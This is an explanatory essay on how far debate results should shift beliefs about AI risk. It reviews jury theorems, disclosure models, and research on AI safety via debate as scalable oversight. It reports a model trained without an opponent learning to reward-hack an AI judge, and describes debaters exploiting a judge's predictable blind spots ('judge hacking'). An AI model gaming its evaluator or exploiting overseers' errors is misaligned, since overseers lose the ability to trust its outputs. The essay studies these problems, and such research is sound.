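An audience vote is weaker evidence than the number of voters suggests, because their errors are not independent. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved in 1785 that if each voter is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Suppose that each of 1,000 voters has a 55% chance of being right and that they favour Mireille by 550 to 450. If their errors were independent, the likelihood ratio in her favour would be (0.55/0.45) to the power of 100, or more than 500 million, which is far more than a 55% vote can justify.

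The mistake is to treat the errors as independent. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, imagine that the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Every juror sees the same hair, so adding jurors doesn't correct the error. In their model, the truth affects the votes only through this shared evidence. They prove that as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, so even a unanimous vote by ten million jurors might leave room for reasonable doubt.

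The spectators at a debate all base their votes on the same evidence, the debate itself. Suppose that the speakers are evenly matched and that the expert who is right performs better 62% of the time, as in the model with t = 0.5. If a single spectator can tell which performance was better 70% of the time, that spectator's vote for Mireille has a likelihood ratio of 1.22 and raises Ruth's probability that Mireille is right from 50% to 55%. A majority for Mireille among a thousand such spectators would leave almost no doubt that she performed better, which would raise Ruth's probability to 62%. A majority among a million would also raise it only to 62%, because the mistaken expert may still have performed better.

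A unanimous vote doesn't help either. Dietrich and List show that in a large enough jury of equally competent members, unanimity supports a verdict no more than the majority such members would be expected to produce. A landslide would mean more if the experts who outperformed their opponents by a wide margin were mostly right, but Ruth would need separate evidence of that.

Secret ballots stop voters from copying each other, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, anything that affects many voters at once can still make them err together. Its examples include shared evidence, shared concepts and a noisy or overheated room. At a debate on AI, a funny speaker, a clumsy moderator or a film about killer robots that half the audience has seen could have the same effect. A large audience may still do somewhat better than a small one. Dietrich and Spiekermann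 (2012) prove, under more realistic assumptions than Condorcet's, that large groups are fallible but outperform small ones.

### Motions that are not simply true or false

In the example so far, Mireille has been either right or wrong, but the motion in a debate on AI risk is rarely clear enough for that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that jury theorems need some fact that makes an answer correct, and that in politics the difficulty is often that the question is ambiguous. The motion that AI poses an existential threat is ambiguous because it doesn't specify the size of the threat.

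Ruth can avoid some of this ambiguity by applying Bayes' rule to estimates of the risk instead of to the motion. Suppose she thinks the available evidence is equally likely to support a risk of 1%, 10% or 50%. Mireille argues that the risk is high, and the speakers are evenly matched. Mireille wins 62% of the time if the correct figure is 50%, half the time if it is 10%, because each side is then partly right, and 38% of the time if it is 1%. If Mireille wins, Ruth should assign a probability of about 25% to the 1% figure, 33% to the 10% figure and 41% to the 50% figure. Her average estimate of the risk rises from about 20% to 24%.

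A voter might well accept a 10% risk in return for new medicines but reject a 50% one. If instead any risk above 5% made the motion true and gave Mireille the full truth advantage, her win would raise Ruth's probabilities for the 10% and 50% figures by the same factor, so it wouldn't help Ruth judge which was closer.

Debates about policy are even harder to interpret. Whether governments should pause AI development depends on the risk, how much people value faster economic growth, and whether they trust governments to enforce a pause. Mireille might win that debate because the audience dislikes AI companies. Ruth would then have little reason to change her estimate of the risk, even if a pause were the right policy.

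### Speakers chosen for their skill

Organisers look for experts who are good on stage, and how they choose them affects the value of the result as evidence. If they judge speakers by their performance on unrelated subjects, and each camp has equally good speakers, they will tend to produce even matches. An even match gives Ruth better evidence than a mismatch, which the stronger debater would probably win whichever side was right. If one camp has far more trained speakers, choosing the best from each side may instead produce a large skill gap.

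Choosing speakers by how well they argue *about AI risk* can make the result useless as evidence. Suppose the organisers want a close contest, so they find Mireille an opponent she beats exactly half the time on this motion. If she is right, that helps her, so she must be the weaker debater by t. If she is wrong, she must be the stronger debater by t. She wins half the time in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Real organisers can't match speakers so precisely, and they can choose only among experts who accept. But the more closely they match speakers on past debates about the same question, the closer the likelihood ratio gets to 1.

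Yet skilled speakers may make the *content* of a debate more informative, even when the result is not. In *Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009), 95 students at Cardiff University read a fictional pupil's application to study mathematics. Some then read a reference in which his maths teacher said only that he was punctual and tried to look smart, and they rated him less suitable afterwards. The same remark did no harm when it followed strong praise of his mathematics, and had no reliable effect when it came alone from a tutor who saw him once a term. The students apparently reasoned that a maths teacher who wanted to help him would have mentioned his mathematical ability if he had any.

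Ruth can reason the same way about a well-prepared expert. If one of the ablest sceptics has two hours to explain why people will be able to control advanced AI, and offers only that someone can always pull the plug, Ruth has some reason to suspect that the sceptics have nothing better. An amateur who gave the same argument would tell her much less. But this inference depends on whether she can recognise that the argument is weak and whether the expert was trying to give the strongest one. A speaker who wants to win votes may leave out a strong argument that takes twenty minutes to explain and use a weaker one that gets a laugh.

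## Formal models of when argument favours the truth

Economists and computer scientists have modelled debates in which both sides want only to win, and have worked out when the side that is right should still win. This depends on what the speakers can hide, how much they can say and what the judge can check.

### Rivals who can hide facts but not fake them

In 1986 the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed how a decision maker can rely on information from interested parties. In disclosure models like theirs, anyone can verify evidence once a speaker produces it, so speakers can withhold facts but can't invent them.

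Suppose that two facts bear on whether a company can contain its next AI model: whether the monitor worked in its last test, and whether staff keep it switched on. Mireille and Osman know both facts, and Ruth knows neither. The monitor worked, but staff often switch it off. If Osman speaks alone, he reports only the successful test. If Mireille is also present, she produces the staff records, and Ruth learns both facts. Ruth would also learn both if the facts were different, because each would help one of the speakers, who would reveal it. She still has to weigh the facts, but she doesn't have to guess what anyone is hiding.

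Without Mireille, Ruth would have to interpret Osman's silence about the staff. If she were sure he knew the news, she could infer from his silence that it was bad, since he would have mentioned good news. But he may not know. Suppose the news is equally likely to be good or bad, and Osman has a 50% chance of knowing it. He stays silent whenever the news is bad and half the time when it is good, so his silence raises the probability of bad news only from 50% to 67%. Mireille's records would raise it to 100%.

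An opponent is this useful only if they know the fact and want to make it public. If Mireille and Osman both build their careers on the same unreliable safety tests, perhaps neither will mention how unreliable the tests are. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) similarly argues that AI debaters have a reason to cooperate, possibly at the expense of accuracy, if one side's gain is not the other's loss.

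*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) studies speakers who hold different evidence and must pay to disclose it, for example in lawyers' fees or lost trade secrets. If Osman has a mildly helpful fact, he expects Mireille's evidence to move Ruth some way towards the truth even if he says nothing, so he gains less by paying to reveal his fact. Each speaker discloses less when the other discloses more, and the judge can be worse off with two opposed speakers than with one. If hiding evidence is costly instead, perhaps because a whistleblower might expose it, a second speaker makes the first disclose more, and the judge always benefits.

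### Too many facts for the time available

Ruth learned both facts about the monitor because the speakers had time to present them. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) consider a judge who can hear only two arguments in total. There are five facts, each of which favours one side, and the side with at least three should win. Both speakers know all five facts, and neither can lie. If each speaker makes one argument, a judge who simply counts points will see a draw in 30 of the 32 possible combinations, because a speaker has nothing to say only when all five facts favour the other side.

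The judge can do better by deciding in advance which replies count as answers. Under one of the best rules, Mireille raises a fact that favours her, and Osman wins only if he can reply with a particular fact that favours him:

| Mireille raises | Osman must reply with |
|---|---|
| Fact 1 | Fact 2 |
| Fact 2 | Fact 3 or 5 |
| Fact 3 | Fact 4 |
| Fact 4 | Fact 2 or 5 |
| Fact 5 | Fact 1 or 4 |

If only facts 1, 3 and 5 favour Mireille, she ought to win, but she loses whatever she says, because Osman can answer fact 1 with fact 2, and fact 3 or 5 with fact 4. If only facts 1 and 2 favour her, she ought to lose, but she wins by raising fact 1, to which Osman has no valid reply. The rule also fails when only facts 3 and 4 favour her, and gives the right verdict in the other 29 combinations. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule can do better when each speaker makes one argument in turn. If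 one speaker makes both arguments, the judge errs in at least four combinations, and if the two speak simultaneously, the expected number of errors is at least five.

The rule looks arbitrary, since all five facts carry equal weight, but people seem to find some replies more fitting than others. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 62 students to imagine a debate about whether education had improved in most capital cities. Their opponent has shown that it got worse in Amsterdam, and they have time to name only one city where it got better. 78% of the students chose Brussels over Cairo, Manila and Mexico City, although distance from Amsterdam was irrelevant to the question. This may be sensible, because someone who answers "Amsterdam" with "Cairo" seems to admit that education got worse in Brussels too. Ruth might likewise be suspicious if Osman answers a point about an AI's goals by talking about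 its electricity supply.

Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a debate in which the judge checks only one of five facts and always reaches the right verdict. Mireille lists three facts that she says favour her, and Osman wins only if he proves that one of them favours him. He can't do this if she has three favourable facts to list. If she has fewer, any list of three must contain a false claim, and he knows which one it is.

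### Debate between AI systems

Computer scientists have applied the same idea to much harder questions. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, proposed using debate to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue, a person decides which of them said the most useful true things, and training rewards the winner. The proposal depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues call this an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

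Counting prime numbers illustrates how debate can favour the truth. Suppose a judge has time to test whether one number is prime, but not to test a million. An AI system, Alice, says that there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. Her opponent, Bob, challenges her, so she has to say how many there are in each half of the range. If her two figures add up to 78,499, at least one must be wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then has to split that half in two, and so on. After about twenty splits, one number is left that she has misclassified, and the judge tests it.

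A judge who can make only quick checks and hears one adviser can settle questions in NP, the class of questions whose answers are easy to verify once somebody has found them. Irving and colleagues prove that, with two perfect debaters, the same kind of judge could settle any question in PSPACE, a class that most experts believe is much larger than NP. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation would take longer than the age of the universe.

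Debates of this kind can be short because the speakers follow a single line of argument to its end. A speaker needs to refute only one of the opponent's arguments and can ignore the rest. That conflicts with Goldman's test, under which ignored points count against an expert. If Osman ignores four of Mireille's points and refutes the fifth, he does badly on Ruth's tally but wins under Irving and colleagues' rules. Their rule makes sense if Mireille's conclusion depends on all five points, but less sense if the points are separate pieces of evidence, because four remain unrefuted.

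Irving and colleagues recognise this difficulty and suggest that, when an argument combines many weak pieces of evidence, speakers state how confident they are in each, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the speaker has overstated it. But the pieces may also overlap. If ten worrying test results all came from the same badly built sandbox, they may amount to little more than one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that debate does not yet have a good way to combine correlated evidence. Much of the evidence about AI risk consists of test results, analogies and expert opinions that overlap in this way.

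Irving and colleagues tested debate using pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture and took turns revealing a total of six pixels to a third program, the judge. They could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them. When shown six random pixels instead, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When one debater argued for the true digit and the other had to commit to a false one at the start, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater didn't have to commit and won if the judge named any wrong digit. Human speakers have similar freedom when debating whether AI "poses an existential threat", since they can change what they mean by "threat" as the debate goes on.

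More recently, Google DeepMind's alignment team trained AI models on mathematics problems with known answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that a model trained without an opponent learned to get high scores from an AI judge without solving more problems correctly, and that training by debate reduced this. The result supports the premise that argument favours the truth in mathematics, where the correctness of a step does not depend on who explains it. Tests with human judges have given more mixed results.

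### Arguments too long to refute

Bob could defeat Alice because he knew which of her figures was wrong. But a debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this obfuscated-argument problem in 2020, after running debates between people. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that these debates were mostly about simple but counterintuitive physics questions.

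For example, Alice claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is actually the product of two enormous primes. She divides the possible smaller factors into 1,000 ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false. Bob can show by a quick calculation that the number isn't prime, but this doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them could take longer than a lifetime. If he has to say which claim is false, he has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing correctly. Alice doesn't know which claim is false either, so she doesn't need to know more than Bob to beat him.

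Arguments in ordinary language can have the same defect. Suppose Osman defends a safety plan with forty steps, each with an independent 98% chance of being sound. Every step would seem fine to Ruth, yet the chance that all forty are sound is only 45%. Mireille might rightly sense that the plan will fail and be unable to say where. But she could also say "there must be a mistake somewhere" about a plan with no mistakes, and Ruth could not tell the two cases apart.

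Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Alice, the prover, still breaks her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, now gives a probability that each claim is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then choose a claim and say whether his probability is too high or too low. In the example, Bob gives each of the 1,000 claims a 99.9% chance of being true, which fits his view that exactly one is false. Alice doesn't know where the factor is, which helped her before but now prevents her from showing that any of these estimates is off.

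They prove that an honest debater can win this game without needing much more computing power than the opponent. The proof applies only to stable arguments, meaning those whose conclusion isn't reversed by small changes in the probabilities. Alice's argument is not stable, because it fails if even one of the 1,000 claims is false. An expert whose true conclusion depends on forty steps all being exactly right would have the same problem and need to find a more stable argument for it.

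### Judges with blind spots

Most of these proofs treat the judge as a computer program that carries out its checks correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) replaces the program with a person, so the guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Occasional random mistakes do limited damage, but predictable ones are more dangerous because a debater can look for them.

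Suppose the judge in the prime-counting debate misjudges only one number in a million, believing that 91 is prime when it is 7 times 13. Alice overstates the count by one and hides the error in whichever range contains 91. Bob correctly points to the false figure every time, which gradually narrows the debate to 91. The judge then declares 91 prime, and Alice wins. Although the judge is almost always right, the verdict is wrong because Alice chose which number the judge had to decide on.

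Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata analyse this weakness, known as judge hacking, in a 2026 paper. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) suggests replacing the single judge with a jury. This is only a partial remedy because jurors, like audience members, may share a bias, and a majority can then be wrong more often than a single judge. If 60% of people think that 91 is prime, a single juror is wrong 60% of the time, while the majority of a jury of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time.

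Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested juries of AI models that read a debate and then discussed it. In juries of seven copies of one model, outnumbered jurors gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In juries that mixed models and personas, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time. An audience that bought tickets because it admires one speaker may be more like the juries of identical models than the mixed ones.

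### Ninety minutes on a stage

A stage debate on AI risk only partly meets these models' assumptions. The truth has its largest advantage on claims that Ruth can check for herself, and a stage debate includes some. But the prime-counting debate ends with a number that the judge can test, while a debate about controlling far more capable systems tends to end with a prediction. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never revealed. They suggest that judges reward a debater who admits ignorance and shows that it is justified. A speaker who did this at an Oxford-style debate might lose votes.

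The speakers rarely have equal access to the evidence either. An employee of an AI company may know of a failed safety test that no outside critic has heard about, and then neither speaker both knows about the failure and wants to reveal it. If the critic is the employee and has signed a confidentiality agreement, disclosure carries a penalty, as in Kartik and colleagues' model. Even evidence that both speakers know may not reach the audience clearly. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* warns that a losing debater may deliberately complicate the debate to make the outcome more random.

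Speaking time is also limited. If introductions, questions and voting take twenty minutes of a 90-minute debate, each side has 35 minutes to speak, and a speaker can use up the other side's time by making a few quick claims that are slow to refute. Doing this deliberately is called the Gish gallop. It would fail under Irving and colleagues' rules, because the other side would need to refute only one of the claims. But they worry that human judges may see one point exposed as misleading and still believe another that moved them.

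A refutation helps the honest debater only if the judge follows it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 debates about logic puzzles in which an AI judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge didn't make use of this. The judge had a full transcript, whereas spectators at a live debate hear each reply only once.

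## Experiments in which judges could be marked right or wrong

An honest debater can expose a false claim and still lose if the judge misses the rebuttal. To find out how often human judges make this mistake, researchers have measured the accuracy of their verdicts in debates on questions with known answers.

That figure means little without a comparison, because some judges know the answer beforehand and others could work it out from one side's arguments alone. Most of these experiments therefore include consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer with no opponent. The adviser argues for the false answer about half the time, and the judge can usually ask questions. Ruth is in a similar position to the judge when she watches an interview with one AI researcher instead of a debate.

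### Stories the judge has not read

The early experiments used QuALITY, a collection of hard comprehension questions about long texts. The debaters read the text, and the judge chose between two answers. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues tried debates in which each side spoke only once or twice, and found that the debates did not help the judges. These judges could skim the text for a limited time, so they could find out most of what the debaters knew on their own.

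In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Julian Michael and colleagues hid the text from the judges and let the debates run longer. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time when people debated, compared with 74% with a human consultant. Their accuracy was 78% when AI models debated, no better than the 80% they achieved with an AI consultant. The AI consultants were much worse than the human ones at arguing for a false answer, so judges often recognized that it was false without an opponent's help.

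Some judges were also far better than others. The two best, who both co-wrote the study, got all 36 of their human debates right, and everyone in the top half scored at least 90%. Human debates, the most informative format Michael and colleagues measured, gave judges only 0.09 bits of information per round. One bit is enough to settle an evenly balanced question.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested AI debaters that drafted 16 versions of a speech and delivered the best one. Human judges reached as much as 88% accuracy, more than with a single consultant or no adviser. Making the debaters more persuasive raised accuracy, while making consultants more persuasive lowered it. A more persuasive speaker makes better use of the available evidence, and the honest side of a debate usually has more of it, whereas a more persuasive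 consultant with a false answer misleads more people.

Debaters in these experiments could quote the text, and the judge could trust that the quotations were genuine. Suppose a judge has to decide why a lighthouse keeper put out the lamp. One debater says the keeper wanted to wreck a ship, and quotes him cursing its captain. The other quotes the next page, where the keeper sees pirates steering by the light. Neither debater can invent a line, so the judge can compare the two passages without having read the story.

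Kenton and colleagues then tested a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), with AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers picked the consultant's answer at random. Judges also did better with debate than when answering alone if the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed when the debaters had no such text.

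### COVID-19 claims and people with firm views

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) wanted judges with strong feelings about the subject. They screened 650 people and chose 68, half of whom held mainstream scientific views on COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical of those views.

The questions came from a set of 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. People could not necessarily infer the answers from their general outlook. Someone who believes masks work, for example, may still not know how much worse a homemade cloth mask is than a surgical one.

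In the debates, one copy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, argued that a claim was true and another argued that it was false. Both could cite reference sources. Each debate had three rounds, and the judge could question either debater in each round. In consultancy, a single copy of GPT-4o argued for one answer, which was right half the time. There were 448 sessions of each format, lasting about 11 minutes on average. Judges gave an answer before and after each session.

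Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With consultancy, accuracy stayed roughly the same, moving from 61.4% to 60.0%. The final gap of ten percentage points is too large to attribute to chance.

Rahman and colleagues report that debate helped mainstream judges most, with an advantage over consultancy of 15.2 points, against 4.7 for sceptical judges. Most of that difference comes from the consultancy sessions, in which a lone consultant made mainstream judges 7.5 points less accurate and sceptical judges five points more accurate. Debate improved both groups by about seven points, from 64.2% to 71.1% for mainstream judges and from 62.0% to 69.0% for sceptical ones, so the smaller advantage for sceptics doesn't mean they learn little from debate.

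Judges also became overconfident, particularly when they said they were more than 80% sure. A standard measure of such errors is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual outcome. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% would score 0.25. Judges did slightly better than that after debates (0.231) and worse after consultancy (0.335), in which they heard only one adviser.

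The June 2025 version of the study also used claims about climate change, but only with AI judges. On the COVID-19 claims, AI judges with personas modelled on the human participants were more accurate than the participants themselves, reaching 78.5% after debates. Models may already have learned some of the answers in training, so this doesn't show that they follow arguments better than people do.

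### Little-known science and balanced beliefs

Carro and colleagues looked for subjects on which people had opinions but little knowledge. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, including quantum computers, images of black holes and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules), and wrote ten pairs of specific statements about each. One statement in each pair was true. Two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each writing three contributions of at most 100 words. Across five experiments, 507 people each judged only one question.

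Every participant first chose between two general statements, such as that people have or have not built supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements. The true one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so constrained an existing market, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and gave up when supersonic travel proved unviable. After reading the debate, participants chose again.

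Carro and colleagues kept the numbers of people with true and false general beliefs roughly equal, discarding responses at random from the larger group if necessary. This let them count both the errors that a debate corrected and the errors that it caused. If nearly everyone had started with true beliefs, a debate could have done little except mislead them, and if nearly everyone had started with false ones, even random answers afterwards would have looked like progress.

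Balancing also lowers baseline accuracy. Of the 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, 41.3% chose the true statement the first time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers decided how many mistaken people to include, and the false statements were written to appeal to them, so this figure is not an estimate of what the public knows.

After the debate, 57.6% chose the true statement. The average conceals a large difference between the groups:

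| General belief | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| True (47 people) | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| False (45 people) | 20.0% | 44.4% |

People with a false general belief gained most, but more than half of them still gave the wrong answer. Final accuracy therefore depends heavily on what the audience believes at the start. If 80% of the participants had started with the true general belief and each group had responded as it did, accuracy would have risen from about 53% to about 65%.

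The evidence that accuracy improved is stronger than the evidence that it ended up above chance. Nineteen people switched from the false statement to the true one and only four switched the other way, an imbalance that chance would rarely produce. But the final figure of 57.6% is 53 people out of 92, and 92 people flipping coins would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time.

In consultancy, accuracy among 80 people fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a drop that could be due to chance. But their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100, more than it did in debate. A spectator who feels much better informed after an interview may have learned nothing about which side is right.

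Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same subject. For example, someone who read about American policy on supersonic flight might be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the question before the debate and 58.4% on the different one afterwards. People may have learned something general about the subject, but the study was too small to establish this.

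### Three judges instead of one

Carro and colleagues also tested whether combining several people's judgments would help. After the experiment, they sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted each group's votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the latter being the highest accuracy of any method in the study that used human judges.

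The weighting itself made little difference. Of 72 groups, a simple majority was right in 45 (62.5%) and the most accurate method in 47 (65.3%). Individual judges who had read debates provide better evidence that confidence is informative. They were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 75% when they rated their confidence at 85 or more, which they did in just over a quarter of cases.

In one experiment, people read a debate, answered, and then discussed it in an online chat with a few others for up to ten minutes. The discussion did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. If Ruth wants to use her friends' confidence as a guide, she should ask for it before they start discussing the debate.

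These results depend on the researchers' own answer key, which no specialists checked. At least one item looks doubtful. The researchers marked as true the statement that 3D printing has made it possible to manufacture human organs, but someone who rejects it may simply define "organ" more strictly. A few disputed items would not explain the difference between debate and consultancy, but they make the exact percentages less reliable.

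### What the opponent adds

A rise in average accuracy could mean that debate corrects more mistaken judges, or that it misleads fewer of those who were right to begin with. The published figures from both studies make it possible to separate the two:

| Study and format | Judges who started wrong and switched to the truth | Judges who started right and switched to the error |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% | 15% |
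| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 11% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

Adding an opponent did not make mistaken judges more likely to correct themselves in either study, but far fewer judges abandoned a correct answer. Hearing only one side was most dangerous when a consultant contradicted a judge who was right. In the COVID-19 study, about half of the judges in that position gave up the right answer, with no opponent to give them a reason to keep it.

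If the same holds for AI risk, Ruth should prefer a debate to an interview even if she doubts that debates reveal much. Her present view may be correct, and a persuasive podcast guest could talk her out of it. She would probably feel more confident afterwards.

### From accuracy to a likelihood ratio

To use one of these accuracy figures as evidence, Ruth has to convert it into a likelihood ratio. Suppose she hasn't seen a debate between Mireille and Osman, but a friend who saw it sides with Mireille. Suppose also that judges like her friend are right 57.6% of the time, whichever side is correct. Her friend would then side with Mireille 57.6% of the time if Mireille were right and 42.4% of the time if she were wrong. The likelihood ratio is 57.6/42.4, or 1.36, which would raise Ruth's probability that Mireille is right from 50% to 58%.

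Judges of human debates about stories were 84% accurate, which would give a ratio of 5.25. If judges start with no knowledge of the answer and all of their accuracy comes from the debate, the ratios for science topics and stories correspond to truth advantages of about 0.3 and 1.7 in the earlier model of an even match. The illustrative value of 0.5 lies between them. The value for science topics is probably too low, because the researchers deliberately recruited many judges with false beliefs.

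Ruth can learn more if she knows what her friend thought beforehand. Suppose he used to agree with Osman and changed his mind. In the study of little-known science, 35% of judges who started on the wrong side switched, compared with 11% of those who started on the right side. His switch would have a likelihood ratio of about 3.3, enough to raise her confidence in his new side from 50% to 77%. The COVID-19 study gives a similar ratio of about 3. In the science study, a switch after consultancy had a ratio of about 0.9, so it was almost no evidence.

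The figure of 3.3 is rough because only four people switched from right to wrong. The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 to 9. Ruth also can't multiply by the ratio once for each friend who changed his mind, because they all watched the same debate.

### When debate helps

Debate helped most when the debaters knew something that the judge didn't and could prove it. Parrish and colleagues' judges could look at the text themselves and gained nothing from hearing it discussed. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which used AI judges on code and logic problems, describes a critic who decides independently whether a proposed answer is right and then argues for that opinion, giving the judge a second check on the answer. Carro and colleagues summarise this line of research as showing that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers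 from wrong ones.

A very large gap in ability between judge and debaters may also be a problem, because a judge has to understand the arguments. When Carro and colleagues used AI judges without giving them any false beliefs, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2, a capable OpenAI model, from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Human judges improved despite knowing far less than the debaters, so the gap can't be the whole explanation.

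Verified quotations help the judge use what the debaters know. The science debates had none. In the debate about supersonic flight, one debater pointed out that Concorde, a British-French airliner, had begun commercial service in 1976. The other replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't functionally exist. A reader who had never heard of Concorde had to choose between two confident assertions. The COVID-19 debaters cited sources, and the story debaters quoted from a text that contained the answer. Accuracy was highest with the stories and lowest with the science topics, which is what we would expect if checkable evidence helps judges. But the studies also differed in their judges, their questions and what the judges knew beforehand, so the ranking is only suggestive.

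The COVID-19 and science studies used the same AI model for both debaters, so neither side had a lasting advantage in ability. In the model with t = 0.5, the correct side wins 62% of debates between evenly matched speakers. If one speaker is better by 2 and is equally likely to be on either side, the correct side wins only 55%. Laboratory results from matched debaters therefore probably overstate how often the correct side would win a debate between two people of very different ability.

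For debate to help the judge, one of the two answers also has to be right. Elasky and Nakasako let AI debaters choose their own answers to coding and reasoning problems, so both could be wrong. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of the 16 conditions, and showing the judge the answers without any arguments worked at least as well as either method. When both debaters were wrong, the AI judge tended to endorse a plausible-sounding argument, and reading the debate strengthened that tendency.

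### Why AI risk is a harder case

Experts on AI risk know much more than Ruth about how current systems work. But they don't know the answer to the question they are debating, unlike the debaters in the story experiments, who had read the ending. Mireille and Osman have both studied today's AI, and each is making an informed guess about systems that don't exist yet.

The experts can quote from published tests and company announcements, and Ruth can check that the quotations are genuine. But while a quotation from a novel can settle why a character did something, a report that one model escaped from a badly built sandbox can't settle whether a much more capable model would escape from a good one.

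The two experts in a public debate are also unlikely to be evenly matched in debating experience, nerve and charm. Most of the experiments removed some of these differences by using written debates, which judges could read at their own pace. We can therefore learn little from them about how a spectator would respond to a live speaker who sounds more certain than the evidence warrants.

Both experts may also be wrong. If one argues that the risk of extinction is 50% and the other that it is 1%, while the available evidence supports 10%, a judge who must declare a winner has no correct option. The results from coding and reasoning problems suggest that arguments can make the judge's decisions worse in such a case. The judge in those experiments was an AI model, so people may not make the same mistake to the same extent, but an audience that hears only two positions may easily forget that there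 are others.

The choice of questions is another problem, because researchers can mark judges right or wrong only on questions with established answers, usually backed by evidence good enough to convince specialists. The honest debater can draw on that evidence. When specialists still disagree, neither side has evidence that strong, and being right may help a speaker much less. A debater arguing that supersonic airliners have existed can mention Concorde. Mireille has no comparable example of a superintelligent AI escaping human control, and Osman has none of people keeping one under control.

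## Experiments on confidence, fluency, jargon and speaking order

The judges in most of those experiments read their debates, so they couldn't hear a confident voice or see a nervous speaker. Other researchers have tested how much presentation matters by keeping the facts the same or nearly so, changing how a speaker presents them, and checking whether people's judgments change.

### Detective stories with one side rewritten

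Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used four short detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit, and another accused the innocent person whom readers of the original puzzle had suspected most. Judges read each side's account of the facts, then an argument and a rebuttal from each, but never saw the story. The debaters could interpret the evidence but not invent any.

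The researchers then used one of four techniques to rewrite the argument and rebuttal of one side, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

| Technique | What the rewritten side did | Shift in verdicts towards that side |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one early fact and measured all other evidence against it | 9.2 points |
| Fallacies | Relied on bad reasoning, such as attacking a distorted version of the opponent's claim | 7.1 points |
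| Jargon | Described ordinary evidence in legal or forensic language | 7.2 points |
| Verbosity | Spoke at greater length and added another supporting reason | 11.1 points |

Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus if they identified the culprit. On average, rewriting a side's speeches moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Only about 75 people saw each rewriting technique, too few to show that any single one works.

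In the earlier model of skill and truth, this effect equals a skill lead of about 0.37. Being right was worth about 0.3 in the debates on little-known science and 1.7 in the human debates about stories. If only the mistaken side used these techniques, and they worked equally well in those debates, the correct side's chance of winning would fall from 57.6% to 48.5% on the science topics and from 84% to 78% on the stories. The drop is larger on the science topics because being right gave less of an advantage there.

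The 8.6 points is not a reliable estimate of the usual effect of jargon or bad logic, because Liu and colleagues tested only rewrites that had already worked on an AI model. They tried every rewritten debate on six AI judges and kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. This selection is somewhat realistic, since experienced speakers also keep the lines that work.

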